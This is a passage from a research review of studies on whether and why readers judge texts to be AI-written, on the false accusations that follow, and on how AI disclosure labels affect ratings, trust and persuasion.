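Joos and colleagues did not compute a readability score, so their study cannot test the link directly, but one result points the other way. Readers flagged posts from the additional-idea prompt as AI most often (48.6%, against 38.7% for "Refine this post"), and also rated them about a quarter of a point higher on five-point scales of trustworthiness and transparency. One of the three transparency items was "I find this post clear and understandable," so readers may have been more suspicious of posts they found clearer.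 But the higher transparency rating could have come from the other two items, and adding an idea changes more than a post's clarity.

Telling a model not to sound like AI did not help its posts pass as human. Readers flagged 44.6% of them as AI-written, a higher share than when the prompt only asked the model to refine the text.

### Fancy or plain, flawless or full of mistakes

When people describe AI writing in their own words, some call it difficult and others call it simple. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 74 surveys from high school and university students in Vermont. Some students recognised AI by "advanced language" or unnecessary fancy words, others by writing that was "bland", "very plain" or low in sophistication. Some pointed to grammar mistakes and others to the lack of them. One student said that people get suspicious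 when writing is too good. More than 90% of the students felt they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes.

The researchers quote these answers without counting them, so the survey doesn't show whether "fancy" or "plain" is the more common stereotype. They report that students agreed much more about neutrality, which most took as a sign of AI.

Their other source allows counting. Editors of the English Wikipedia can attach a warning to a page they suspect of containing AI text, and can add a reason. Between October 2024 and September 2026 they attached 11,882 such warnings, 6,046 of them with a reason, and the researchers sorted the reasons into types. One warning can have several reasons. These are the commonest that describe the text or its writer:

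| Reason for suspecting AI | Share of the 6,046 |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary typical of language models | 24.3% |
| The same user has a pattern of using AI | 21.7% |
| Superficial analysis | 16.0% |
| Promotional tone | 13.2% |
| Undue emphasis on a subject's significance | 8.6% |
| Formatting code of the kind chatbots produce | 5.1% |

Few of the reasons concern difficulty. The researchers' list includes jargon, wordiness and "overly complex sentences", but none of these is among the 25 most common types, so each accounts for at most 1.4% of the reasons. The list also has a type for smooth prose, which is just as rare. No type describes plain or bland wording, although "superficial analysis" may partly cover the same complaint about content.

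These shares may not represent what readers in general believe. Three editors placed 70% of the warnings. Editors also have to persuade one another, and "I found this hard to read" is unlikely to do that. Many of them draw on a shared Wikipedia page that lists signs of AI writing, and 40.4% of the reasons cite it. The picture test also showed that the reasons people give for a verdict can be a poor guide to what influenced it.

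Students thought neutral, unemotional writing was AI-generated, while Wikipedia editors thought this of enthusiastic writing. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to a mismatch between a text and its setting. People expect opinions from friends but not from encyclopedias. The complaints support this explanation, since people often called a text "overly formal" or "too detailed", which implies that they had a suitable level in mind.

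If this applies to difficulty, a text would look like AI when it is harder than its setting calls for. That would fit Markowitz's result, because his readers saw short summaries meant for the public and found some of them full of technical terms. It would also fit the participant in Velasquez and Teston's study who suspected AI because an undergraduate's abstract used semicolons. Unlike the simpler claim, it also implies that unusually easy text should look like AI where readers expect demanding prose, such as in a philosophy journal. None of the studies here tested that. The study of liver surgeons comes closest, and their verdicts were unrelated to difficulty.

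### Old expectations and newer models

Readers' idea of AI writing may also be out of date. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility indirectly with haiku. The researchers mixed 12 haiku from each of six models with 12 prize-winning human ones. Each of 144 students at Japanese universities judged 12 poems, half of them by a single model, and rated them for qualities such as fluency and how much they liked them.

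| Model | Correct judgements, human and AI haiku together |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50.3% |
| StableLM-7B | 52.4% |
| LLM-JP | 59.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 61.1% |
| LLaMA-2 (Japanese version) | 67.0% |

With GPT-5's haiku, readers had a d′ of about zero. With those of LLaMA-2, a much older model, it was about 0.9.

As with the poems by ChatGPT 3.5, readers tended to call a haiku human when they liked it. Liking had the largest odds ratio (1.72), followed by haiku-like wording (1.36) and fit with the theme (1.33). Readers were also more likely to call a haiku human if it was easy to understand, but this effect was smaller. Given one haiku that a reader called human and one that a reader called AI, a statistical model using these ratings ranked the two correctly 79% of the time. On the same measure, its score for predicting whether the reader was right was 50.5%, practically chance.

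Oddi and colleagues suggest that readers expect AI to choose poorer words and write less coherently, as older systems did. This resembles the explanation that readers mistake difficulty for the nonsense older models produced, but it concerns quality more than difficulty. The results fit their suggestion, since a reader who looks for poor wording will often catch LLaMA-2 and rarely catch GPT-5.

StableLM-7B complicates this account because it is a small and fairly old model, yet readers were no better at telling its haiku from human ones than they were with GPT-5's. The researchers discarded every haiku that broke the form or lacked a seasonal word, which removed 37.5% of StableLM's attempts, more than for any other model. This filtering may have hidden some of its weaknesses. The study also did not ask students what they thought AI writing was like.

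Better evidence of outdated expectations comes from the avid readers of translated novels. After the study, 12 of the 15 said they had expected the AI translations to be worse or easier to spot.

The same 12 human haiku appeared alongside each model's haiku. Readers called them human 52% of the time when the other poems were GPT-5's and 69% of the time when they were LLaMA-2's, so the other poems must have made the difference. Someone who has just read a clumsy poem will probably find the next one more human. If difficulty works the same way, how hard a text seems relative to what the reader has just read may matter as much as how hard it is.

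### People who write with chatbots

Ordinary readers may judge by difficulty because they have no better cue. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* reports the most thorough test of experienced readers, using English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. The researchers first gave 60 articles to five people, four of whom seldom or never wrote with chatbots. The fifth edited AI text every day and judged nearly every article correctly, so the researchers recruited four more people with a similar background, who did about as well.

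| | Four who seldom or never write with chatbots | Five who often do |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they recognised | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles they took for AI | about 52% | 3 to 4% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 0.1 | over 3 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers stated the link more plainly than any others in these studies. They took any "fancy" or uncommon word, or any neutral tone, as a sign of AI, and so mistook about half of the human authors for AI. They were nearly as confident as the experienced readers.

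The experienced readers relied instead on particular words that the models use especially often, such as "testament" and "crucial", and did not treat an unusual word as evidence in itself. This knowledge was enough for most of the researchers' later tests. The five rounds covered 300 articles, including text from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro and articles that the researchers had paraphrased to escape detection. The majority vote of the five experienced readers misclassified one article.

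The five readers still gave some weight to ease of reading. One praised a human article whose style was "simplified in the best way possible", and another took short, choppy sentences as a human trait. One of the five relied heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. This reader caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 16.7% of o1-pro's articles once the model began to use contractions and slang. When the researchers told the model which clues to avoid, the figure fell to zero, while each of the other four readers still caught at least 86.7%.

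Frequent use of AI did not help the Czech readers described earlier, so experience alone cannot explain these scores, but the type of experience may. People who edit a chatbot's prose know that a machine wrote it, which works like the feedback that improved the Czech readers' accuracy, while those who ask it for recipes or facts have little reason to study its style. The articles were also several times longer than the Czech passages, and professionals working for pay may have read more carefully.

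High accuracy does not always require this sort of expertise. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students at a Chinese university which of two passages on the same topic was more likely written by AI. About 93% of those who had just heard a lecture on logical argument were right, as were 90% of the others. But everyone judged the same pair of passages. One, by a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, was well organised and abstract. The other, by a student, was vivid and full of familiar examples. The experiment therefore shows that this passage was easy to recognise, but gives little evidence about readers or AI text in general.

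It does show that readers can prefer a text they believe an AI wrote. Students also rated how well each passage argued its case, and 33 of them gave the AI passage the higher mark. Only about 11 students misidentified it, so at least two thirds of those 33 rated it higher despite identifying it correctly. One wrote, in some dismay, "I prefer the first one." The readers of novels, by contrast, almost always believed that a human wrote the text they preferred. Readers apparently don't need their own preference to judge who wrote a text when the signs of AI are strong enough. Here the AI wrote the abstract text, so a reader who associated abstract prose with machines would have been right.

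### Models trained on one author's books

The experienced readers' knowledge was all about how chatbots normally write. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, removed much of that style by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected texts, here the complete works of a single author. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from American creative writing programmes, to imitate passages by 50 acclaimed authors, and had models do the same. The writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

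When the models were given only a prompt with examples, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. After the models were fine-tuned, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62%. The lay readers preferred the AI passages in both conditions and often explained that the writing was easier to follow, while the writers talked about voice and imagery.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon then interviewed 21 of the writers, who learned that AI had written passages they had preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. The study didn't test whether they could, because it measured which passage people preferred and never asked who wrote it. The writers' literary training is also a different skill from knowing a chatbot's habits. Readers who spotted "testament" and "crucial" might find other clues in fine-tuned prose, but the clues they relied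 on most would probably be gone.

Fine-tuning matters less for readers who judge a text by how easy it is to read. The lay readers liked the AI passages even before fine-tuning. If people also believe that writing they like is human, as the results for haiku and novels suggest, these readers would have taken much of the AI writing for human even then.

### When the link holds

Readers most consistently judge harder text to be AI-written when they have no special knowledge of the subject or of AI writing, and the text is a short, unsigned piece of prose. The evidence gets weaker the more a case differs from these conditions.

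| Readers and texts | Does harder text read as AI? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers of short prose (science summaries, online profiles, Czech passages, articles) | Yes, modestly | Fairly high that the two go together, low that difficulty itself is the cause |
| Ordinary readers of poems and translated novels | Partly: they take what they like for human, and ease is one reason for liking it | Moderate |
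| Specialists reading in their own field | No sign of it | Low, with three judges and 14 texts |
| LinkedIn users reading posts that AI has polished | Possibly the reverse | Low, with no direct measure of difficulty |
| People who often write with chatbots | Mostly not, because they look for particular words and habits | Moderate for models from 2024, low for newer or fine-tuned ones |

The choice of AI model seems to have less effect on the link between perceived complexity and readers' judgments than on whether those judgments are correct. Readers tended to judge easier or more likeable text as human whether the AI model was GPT-2, GPT-4o or GPT-5. Whether this misled them depended on whether the AI text or the human text was easier. No study has yet tested how ordinary readers use difficulty to judge text from the newest models, and a chatbot will write at almost any level of difficulty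 if asked.

None of these experiments has shown a full reversal, in which readers reliably take the easier of two texts for AI. The case for one rests on the students who called AI writing plain or bland, the readers who distrust overly polished prose, and the LinkedIn posts. A reversal is most likely where people expect difficult writing and get smooth prose.

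## When readers suspect AI, and whom they suspect

In nearly every experiment described so far, researchers asked readers who or what had written a text. Nobody asks them this in daily life, and a reader who never wonders about the author has no reason to treat a long word as a clue. The link between difficulty and suspicion therefore matters only when readers raise the question themselves.

### The default assumption of a human author

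Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people who receive an ordinary message think of AI at all. In November 2024 they recruited 647 American adults for a study of social perceptions, without mentioning AI. Each participant imagined getting an email from someone called Alex: a thank-you note from a close friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a cover letter for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT-4o had written all four, and Zhu and Molnar varied only what participants learned about the source.

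Participants then rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, such as sincere, intelligent and diligent. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score, where 0 is the average for everyone who read the same email.

| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

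Participants thought far worse of Alex when they believed a chatbot had written the email. But those who learned nothing about who wrote it liked Alex as much as those who believed Alex had written all of it.

The "either" group allows an estimate of how likely readers thought AI was. Suppose that an unsure reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions that people form when they are certain, and that *p* is the probability the reader gives to AI. Then

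0.13 = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94)

Solving for *p* gives about 0.19, so even readers who had just heard that a chatbot might be the author treated this as roughly a one-in-five chance. For the group that was told nothing, the same calculation gives a *p* of about zero, and at most 0.06 within the margin of error.

Both estimates could be too low. Zhu and Molnar point out that readers may give a sender the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being fooled. Such a reader could think AI use quite likely and still rate Alex kindly. But kindness alone does not explain why just mentioning a chatbot lowered the average from 0.43 to 0.13. Most readers in the group that was told nothing had probably not considered that AI might be involved.

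Participants had good reason to consider that a message might involve AI, since 45.7% of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks. Yet on average they guessed that only 42.4% of Americans had ever done so, and only 34.0% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may prefer not to believe that those close to them use AI this way.

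*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants. The new messages included a post about a summer internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. The result was the same. Readers who were told nothing about how a message was written assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. Lower ratings of effort, and of how well the message reflected the sender's feelings, statistically accounted for the whole penalty for using AI. However, the same people gave all these ratings, so the data cannot show that a belief about effort came first.

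Molnar writes in The Conversation that when people knew nothing about a message's author, those who used AI at least every other day assumed a human had written it as readily as those who never used AI. When they knew that AI had written the message, the frequent users judged the sender a little less harshly.

Both experiments relied on imagined situations, and neither varied how hard the messages were to read, so we don't know whether a difficult message would have made readers suspect AI. They might instead have thought less of the sender, as Oppenheimer's readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words. The default may also have weakened since 2025. Hindi (2026), in *Does a typo prove you’re human?*, describes "Did AI write that?" as a new online insult.

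### Where suspicion is common

Molnar told Dolan that academics may be living in a bubble, because checking for AI is now part of most instructors' work. Posts on Reddit give some idea of the conflicts that follow. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025), a study that sorted posts about AI in education by hand, reports 118 from teachers who believed they had caught students cheating with AI, and 108 from students who said they had been falsely accused, usually over a writing assignment. The students' posts drew 4,893 comments, about 45 each, compared with 12 for each of the teachers' posts. These counts don't measure how often accusations are false, because students who feel wronged have more reason to post than students who cheated, and nobody checked the stories.

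Hiring is another such setting, although there the researchers raised the question of AI use themselves. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, ran three experiments in which participants assessed the work of fictional freelance writers and said whether they suspected the writers of using AI. Participants rated suspected writers lower and were less willing to hire them. This could mean that suspicion makes writers less likely to be hired, but participants may also have suspected AI because they already thought the writing was poor.

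Amazon reviews come closer to showing what readers do unprompted. Of the 863 critical reviews that Dibia collected in early 2026, 38 alleged AI authorship. Thirteen of these were among the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI, and all 13 concerned just three titles. Such accusations were rare for other subjects, including gardening (8 of 141 reviews), computer security (6 of 111) and American history (1 of 130). Satisfied customers presumably accuse authors less often, so the rate among all readers is probably lower, which fits the default that Zhu and Molnar found.

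Among book reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 7.0% for books on other technical subjects and 4.4% for non-technical books. Reading about AI would make the accusation come to mind more easily, but books about AI may also contain more AI text. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers. Dibia could not find out which books AI had helped to write.

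Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to mention AI. The rest gave these reasons:

| Main evidence for the accusation | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose, such as dashes or repeated patterns | 8 |
| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor grammar, coherence or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images or chatbot formatting | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
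| Factual errors | 2 |
| A style unlike the author's other work | 1 |

The kind of evidence matters more than the number of accusers. A buyer can check whether a figure in a colouring book has leaves growing out of its head, or whether an author can be traced, but can't check a complaint about style in the same way. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019 of being written by AI, and were almost certainly wrong, because the books came out years before ChatGPT existed.

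None of these reviewers cited difficulty as a reason to suspect AI, and some complained that the text was too simple. The reviewer of the 2019 book, a machine-learning textbook, disliked its "simple explanations that read like copied from ChatGPT". Another thought that a book about making money with ChatGPT was fit for "third graders" and blamed the chatbot. These buyers had paid for expertise and found the text too thin, and a reversal of the usual link seemed most likely among such readers. A handful of angry reviews cannot establish that reversal, but they are the clearest cases so far of readers who, unprompted, took easy text for AI.

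### Readers with a stake in the answer

In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested whether members of such communities could identify AI advice on one another's behalf. They took questions about diabetes and back pain from a Reddit forum whose moderators verify the credentials of people who answer as medical professionals. Each of 252 British participants read three questions about one of the conditions. Every question came with a reply from either a professional on the forum or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and participants judged who had written it. Half the participants had the condition or lived with someone who did. Across both groups, half had first practised on three other replies, with feedback and notes that pointed out signs of AI such as repetition.

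People who were familiar with the condition or had training did no better than others. Overall, participants judged about 47% of the diabetes replies correctly, which is no better than chance, and 67% of the back pain replies.

The readers' comments suggest that the two conditions differed because GPT-3.5's writing about diabetes seemed warmer than its advice on back pain. For diabetes, 29 comments mentioned the presence of emotion and 13 mentioned personal attention, compared with 1 and 2 for back pain. Formality may also have played a part. Sixteen readers complained of formal language in the back pain advice, compared with 8 for diabetes, and one suggested making a back pain reply more human by removing "the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". Shulman and colleagues offered a different explanation, that the greater complexity of diabetes might make authorship harder to judge.

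The experiment used only three questions per condition, so a few unusually warm replies could have produced the whole difference. GPT-3.5 is also an old model now, and the training was brief. The result is still evidence against relying on community members to detect AI text just because they know the subject. Users of other knowledge communities may also overestimate their ability to detect it. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), most survey respondents felt confident that they could tell AI posts from human ones, but interviewees often struggled to do so.

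### How often an accusation is right

Even readers with some skill will mostly accuse the wrong people if AI text is uncommon. Suppose that AI wrote one text in five, and that readers perform like those in Chein's study of short news and science items, who called 53% of AI texts and 39% of human texts "AI". For 1,000 texts, the numbers are:

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
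| Texts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Texts that readers call AI | 106 | 312 | 418 |

Only 106 of the 418 accusations, about one in four, are right. Random accusations would be right one time in five, so reading the texts adds very little. Most accusations are wrong because human texts outnumber AI texts four to one. Readers accuse a slightly smaller share of the human texts, but that still amounts to more texts in total.

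The general formula, with *b* for the share of texts that AI wrote, *h* for the share of AI texts that readers call AI and *f* for the share of human texts that they call AI, is

share of accusations that are right = *bh* ÷ [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The next table applies it to three groups of readers from earlier experiments. The poetry readers are those whom Porter and Machery told nothing about who wrote the poems. They called 39% of ChatGPT's poems and 45% of the poets' poems AI. The frequent users are the five people who often wrote with chatbots and judged non-fiction articles. The table uses 3.5% as their rate of false accusations.

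| Readers | AI wrote 1 text in 50 | AI wrote 1 text in 5 | AI wrote half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry readers | 2% | 18% | 46% |
| Readers of news and science items | 3% | 25% | 58% |
| Frequent users of chatbots | 35% | 87% | 96% |

The poetry readers do worse than random accusation in every column because they relied on cues that pointed the wrong way. Readers who take difficulty as a sign of AI would also do worse than random wherever people write the harder text. Even the frequent users were almost always right only in their own test, and if AI wrote just one text in 50, most of their accusations would be false.

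Outside an experiment, people don't have to judge every text, and they presumably speak up only when they feel sure. This caution spares most human writers, but an accusation can still be more likely to be false than true. If readers with the average sensitivity in Chein's study, a d′ of 0.40, accused only one human text in 50, signal detection theory predicts that they would also accuse only about one AI text in 20. Out of 1,000 texts, 200 of them by AI, they would make about 26 accusations, and 10 would be right.

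### Who bears the errors

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether autistic people's writing is mistaken for AI text more often than other people's, using software rather than human readers. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text generated by GPT-2. Some posts came from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with a similar style of post.

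The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After Chambers and Kelley controlled for features such as length and predictability, the odds of a flag were 1.25 times as high for the autism forums. Posts from those forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds ratio rose to 1.50.

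The difference is statistically reliable but small, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Some people who post in autism forums are not autistic, and some autistic people post elsewhere, so the measured difference is probably smaller than the real one. The forums also discuss different subjects, which could have widened or narrowed the difference. The detector tested is older than ChatGPT, so the results are weak evidence about current detectors.

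Chambers and Kelley expected autistic writing to be predictable, like AI text, but the posts from the autism forums were about as unpredictable as the others, so the cause of the extra flags is unclear.

Evidence about human accusers is mostly anecdotal. Chambers and Kelley describe a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails and attributed the accusation to being autistic. They also mention an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led her professor to accuse her. Diagnostic guides describe autistic language as formal, rigid and pedantic, which is close to many readers' stereotype of machine prose. It would be reasonable to expect readers to accuse autistic writers more often, but this would need to be tested in an experiment with human judges.

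There is somewhat more evidence for other groups. Kadoma and colleagues, who did use human readers, found some evidence that readers suspect certain demographic groups more than others. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers said so about twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relied on the teenagers' own reports and did not establish whether the accusations came from a teacher's own judgement or a detector.

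Detection software and human readers may also wrongly accuse different people. Detectors tend to flag predictable wording, and a study by Liang and colleagues found that they flagged non-native writers of English more often than native ones. (Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its own product showed this gap only in texts under 300 words.) Readers who suspect long or rare words would instead accuse people with a large vocabulary or a formal style. But some readers also treat clumsy English as a sign of AI, which puts non-native writers at risk too. One reviewer in Dibia's collection suggested three explanations for a book: "AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

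### How writers respond

Writers who fear being accused of using AI can try to change how they write. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) reports that the frequency of the verb "delve" in scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, as researchers took up ChatGPT. Its use fell once people had identified it as a sign of AI, while other words that ChatGPT often uses but that are less well known as signs of AI, such as "significant", kept spreading. Some people also say on social media that they have stopped using dashes.

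Mezeklieva tested how long writers could keep this up. Participants edited a news article to make it read more convincingly as human work, and each edited version went to the next participant, who tried to improve on it. They imagined competing against an advanced language model that had already learned the previous participants' tricks. Through all the planned rounds, every participant found changes that they thought helped.

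Over the rounds, the vocabulary of the articles became steadily less varied. Sentence complexity did not change systematically, and errors increased slightly in the early rounds. Since the participants were trying to sound human, this suggests that they associated a narrower vocabulary with people, roughly as readers do when they take fancy words as a sign of AI. But a less varied vocabulary does not necessarily make a text easier to read, and no independent readers judged whether the edited articles seemed more human.

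In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Daniel Tabach showed writers' texts to other people. The 21 writers each wrote two opinion pieces on remote work, with a chatbot and 15 minutes for each piece. About half had seen a notice that software would check the result for AI. The warned writers spent longer on each piece (693 seconds against 571) and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, although a few gave up on the chatbot entirely. Most writers in both groups still handed in something close to a chatbot reply. On a scale where 1 means a straight copy, the median was 0.95 for the warned group and 0.98 for the others. The two groups' texts were also similar in sentence length, variety of words, contractions and use of the first person.

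The warning made people work harder, but only one writer clearly sounded human. That writer never used the chatbot, and their two pieces won 72% and 76% of their comparisons. They account for most of the warned writers' small advantage with the judges, 54% to 46%. Without that writer, the figure falls to about 52%, which by a rough calculation is no longer reliably different from chance. The calculation also treats every judgement as independent, but the judges all read the same 41 pieces, so the 1,999 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem.

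Deliberate mistakes are another possible disguise. People on dating sites used to hold typos against the writer, according to the researcher Nicole Ellison, whom Hindi quotes. A typo might now reassure readers that a person wrote the text, but some Amazon reviewers cited bad grammar and editing as evidence of AI.

Some people now look for proof outside the finished work. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes a Chinese community of artists who draw on commission. An artist accused there of using AI can draw in a live broadcast while members place bets and judge the result. Molnar reports in the article for The Conversation that employers now give less weight to cover letters and more to recommendations from an applicant's supervisor or from people they have met in person.

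## What readers do with an AI label

A label such as "Author: Claude, an AI system" can save readers from guessing who wrote a text, provided they notice and believe it. Watching an artist draw live also removes the need to guess who made the picture, but a label takes much less effort. Experimenters can choose what a label says, so they can also use it to measure how a belief about authorship changes readers' opinions.

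### The same text under different labels

When readers rate an AI's story below a human's, they may be reacting to the story itself or to what they believe about its author. To isolate the effect of that belief, researchers give everyone the same text and randomly tell some readers that a human wrote it and others that an AI did. Any reliable difference between the groups must then come from the label.

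Studies are more informative when they vary both the label and the actual source. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both for advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. Humans wrote 50 of the pieces and GPT-4 wrote the other 50. In the first experiment, 641 people each rated five pieces from 1 to 5, with the same label on all five. The table gives the average ratings for overall quality.

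| Actual source | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

The AI label lowered the rating by 0.12 for human advice and 0.22 for GPT-4's. GPT-4's advice was rated higher than human advice by 0.49 when both were labelled human and by 0.39 when both were labelled AI. The text therefore mattered more than twice as much as the label, whose effect did not pass the researchers' strict threshold for reliability. A comparison of only truthfully labelled advice (3.64 for human, 3.91 for GPT-4) would have shown that readers preferred the advice labelled AI, but not that the label itself slightly lowered its rating.

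Labels also have to register. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of their first 931 participants for not remembering which label they had seen.

The measured effect of an AI label also depends on what it is compared with. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, compared an AI label with both a human label and no label. They point out that most proposed rules would label only AI text, so no label is the better comparison for judging such rules. But after reading an unlabelled message by GPT-4o, 31% of readers thought an AI had written it, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. That 31% would learn nothing new from an AI label, so a comparison with unlabelled text understates the effect of believing that an AI wrote the text.

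### Stories and poems

The most extensive evidence of a disclosure penalty comes from creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran sixteen experiments with about 27,000 participants in the United States between March 2023 and June 2024. Each participant read one short piece, usually by ChatGPT, and rated its creativity, quality and enjoyment or its general appeal. In most of the experiments, the human label credited the piece to "a participant in a prior study" rather than to an admired writer.

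Readers who believed AI was involved gave ratings 6.2% lower on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine summary, reports an effect of 0.24 standard deviations that was reliable in 14 of the 16 experiments. With an effect of that size, a random reader who saw the human label would rate a piece higher than a random reader who saw the AI label about 57% of the time. The penalty is small, at about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and less than half the gap in Porter and Machery's poetry study, which named famous poets.

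The researchers tried many ways to shrink the penalty. This table is based on the results in the paper's *Online Appendix*.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | Larger for enjoyment of first-person poems; no reliable difference in a repeat with prose |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
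| Judging the piece as art, or for quality and coherence | No difference |
| Reading first about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No difference |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait | Larger in one experiment, unchanged in two repeats |
| Saying that a person wrote the piece with AI's help | About the same as for AI alone |

Several of these looked like discoveries after one experiment but did not hold up in later ones. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the project, suggested that readers penalise AI only for writing that seems distinctly human, such as first-person poems. It found no penalty for short stories about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart and the Mona Lisa, whether factual or invented. Later experiments found a penalty for stories too. The researchers excluded a pilot that included non-fiction, apparently the one with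 these stories, from their pooled analysis, but report similar results with it included.

In the last experiment, 1,572 people read stories that had won a magazine's writing competitions between 2018 and 2022 and were almost certainly written by humans. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and a label saying that a person had written them using AI lowered it by 0.390. The penalty therefore does not depend on weak machine prose, and when readers wrongly believe a writer used AI, that writer can expect to lose about as much appeal as one who did.

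Raj and colleagues think readers rate writing labeled as AI-generated lower because it seems less authentic. Across eight experiments, the label lowered ratings by 0.327 points, but by only 0.034 points after the researchers controlled for ratings of authenticity. This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since readers who have come to dislike a story may well call it inauthentic as a result. In some experiments, ratings of effort or of the author's grasp of human feelings explained the drop just as well, but the researchers prefer authenticity because it explained the drop every time they measured it.

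The researchers tested behaviour only once, by offering 864 readers the chance to give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The label made no reliable difference to how many accepted. However, it also didn't reliably lower the appeal of the writing in that experiment, except when the AI had a human persona, so the result is weak evidence about whether the penalty affects what people choose to read.

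### People who admit to using AI

At work, the person who used AI is usually the one who discloses it, and the disclosure can affect trust in that person. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples. Students trusted a professor who used AI for grading 16% less, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

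These drops are about three times the average penalty for creative writing, though they are only three results out of thirteen experiments. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked the AI's output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology or thought AI accurate also lost trust, but less of it.

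Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower legitimacy, meaning a weaker sense that someone is doing a job properly. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an account for general readers, they add that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. On this view, disclosing AI use lowers trust because it shows that this expectation wasn't met. This view also fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that readers who are told nothing about a message's author think as well of the sender as they would if no AI were involved.

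Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the writer admitted it. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as admission does, for example, a writer who cares only about being trusted loses less on average by keeping quiet, as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The published summaries do not give the actual ratio.

Rae (2024), in *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, gave participants human-written news, travel writing, health information and jokes, attributed to a human, a human with AI assistance or an AI. Participants who thought AI was involved felt more negatively about the creator and were less satisfied, but their judgements of the content did not change.

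### Persuasion, advice and short fiction

Gallegos and colleagues tested whether a label makes an argument less persuasive. Their 1,601 American participants each read one message, written by GPT-4o, supporting a position on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. They rated their support for the position from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Some messages had a label crediting them to an expert AI model, some had a label crediting them to a human policy expert, and some had no label.

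The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, but neither difference was reliable. The margin of error on the comparison with no label rules out a loss of more than about 1.7 points, so a label like this one would reduce a message's effect by less than a fifth. Perceived accuracy and willingness to share did not change reliably either.

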